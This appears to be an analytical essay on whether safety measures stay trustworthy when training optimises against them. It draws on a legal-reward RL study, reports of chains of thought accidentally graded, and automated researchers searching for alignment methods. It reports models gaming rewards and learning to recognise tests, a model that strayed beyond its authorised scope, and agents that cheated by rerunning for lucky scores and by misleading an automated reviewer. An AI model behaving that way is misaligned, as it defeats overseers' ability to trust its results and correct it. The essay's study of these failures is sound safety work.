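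*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* takes a position between these two. It does not rule out any measure in advance, as long as the developer validates with other measures that are uncorrelated with those used in training. Two measures also count as correlated if they tend to get worse together, which is hard to observe. A developer could look for this by training model organisms with known faults against one detector and checking how well other detectors still find the remaining misbehaviour.

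### A diagnostic that failed along with its proxy

A small experiment on legal questions shows how a measure can fail without being part of the training objective. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, an open language model. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and words, regardless of whether the answer was right. To detect over-optimisation, they tracked a Confidence Theater Score, which measures how much a response looks like a lawyer's work on a scale from 0 to 1.

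Accuracy on 320 yes-or-no questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Training had rewarded responses longer than the 256-token limit allowed, and the model was instructed to give its answer last, so many answers may have been cut off. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model learned to avoid committing to an answer.

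The Confidence Theater Score used the same three features as the reward, and in practice it depended almost entirely on length. The score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and ended close to its maximum for nearly every response, correct or not. A developer who treated a high score as a warning would have seen the increase, but the score was already high before training and added little to what the reward showed. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors.

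An independent check can still miss a failure if it is weak. Another of their diagnostics tested whether citations had a plausible form. All 12 case names that the software extracted after training passed. These included "Boxx v. Long", which appeared five times and which they suspect is a memorised pattern. Counting the responses that contained an answer would have exposed the failure at once.

The evidence that accuracy fell as the reward rose is thin. It comes from 84 held-out cases and three checkpoints, all in the first tenth of training:

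| Training step, out of 476 | Reward | Correct answers, out of 84 | Confidence Theater Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 42 | 0.890 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 37 | 0.916 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 28 | 0.937 |

The drop from 42 to 37 could easily be chance, while the drop to 28 is harder to explain that way. The larger comparison leaves no doubt that accuracy collapsed. However, Sahoo and Shenk trained one model once, with a reward they designed to be bad, so the experiment cannot show how often safety tests share faults with the rewards developers use.

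### What developers keep out of training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Under the guidelines, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

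A rule against training on a measure is not enough to keep it out of training. OpenAI disclosed that some of its graders had accidentally seen chains of thought during training. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the research organisation Redwood Research found that OpenAI's evidence ruled out a huge and easily measured effect from this exposure, but not one too weak for OpenAI's methods to detect and still strong enough to make the reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

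Anthropic has made similar mistakes, which Redwood Research criticises in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood warns that training can indirectly optimise a model for a held-out measure. For example, training on examples that resemble a safety test may make a model better at recognising tests. The model might then score better on the safety test without behaving any better elsewhere.

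OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI says it now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a poor result can stop a release, but not how many bad models the tests miss. A later pass will be weaker evidence if OpenAI revises the model against the same tests.

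Two months before that report, OpenAI had found new kinds of failure during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, according to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Its pre-deployment evaluations had missed them. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations and improve the model, and then restored limited access. Internal use was in effect a held-out test, but the new evaluations are not, because they are based on the same failures OpenAI used to improve the model.

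Outside assessors may supply some of that independence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine training data and checkpoints to assess whether training gave the model an incentive to work against its developers' intentions. This could reveal pressure on a safety measure that test results alone would not show. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz objects that the assessors have less access than OpenAI's chief executive promised.

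### Automated researchers that optimise safety benchmarks

A search can also explicitly target safety benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, trained a small open model with it for about 30 minutes, received the model's scores and tried again. The agents knew the names of the benchmarks but never saw the test examples.

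Each search optimised scores on three to five safety benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score a method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero, while one that closed 40% on all three scored 0.4. The researchers also disqualified methods that clearly reduced general ability on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

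The study used its evaluations in different ways, and in a later experiment the main test became the target:

| Evaluation | Search on small open models | Search on an early Claude Opus 4.8 checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety benchmarks | Optimised | Replaced by Petri |
| Held-out safety benchmark | Hidden from the agents, then used to choose among leading methods | No reported role |
| Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations likely to provoke misbehaviour | Test only | Optimised |

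For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the method with the best search score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. This is good evidence, because the held-out benchmark did not influence which method ranked first. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so Petri was the only behavioural test that played no part in the selection. The chosen methods beat the untrained models on Petri for almost every kind of misbehaviour and length of conversation.

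The gains did not generalise when the agents optimised only one benchmark. Chen and colleagues also ran two extra searches that required methods to be unusually novel. The winners matched or beat the ordinary methods on the search benchmarks, but this did not guarantee better behaviour in the Petri audit, where the new method was much better for power seeking and worse for sycophancy.

The best methods also beat the proposals of 28 experienced safety researchers, but this comparison favours the agents. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, which biases it upward (the winner's curse). Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

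In the later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best reached an alignment score of 65% on Petri, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made the model more likely to recognise a test. But the search optimised the Petri score, so the 65% is much weaker evidence than the Petri results for the small models.

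Neither experiment shows that the trained models are safe in general. Chen and colleagues studied only misbehaviour that people already knew how to measure, and did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. A search like theirs cannot target failures that no benchmark covers, such as those OpenAI discovered through internal use.

Monitoring confirmed that agents cheated on the search in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, the agent imitated a benchmark's format in the training data or misled the automated reviewer about a banned plan. None of the 39 attempts produced a reported method, and only one, a lucky rerun, reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4% includes only detected cheating. If the monitor caught 60% of the cheating, the true rate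 would be about 4%.
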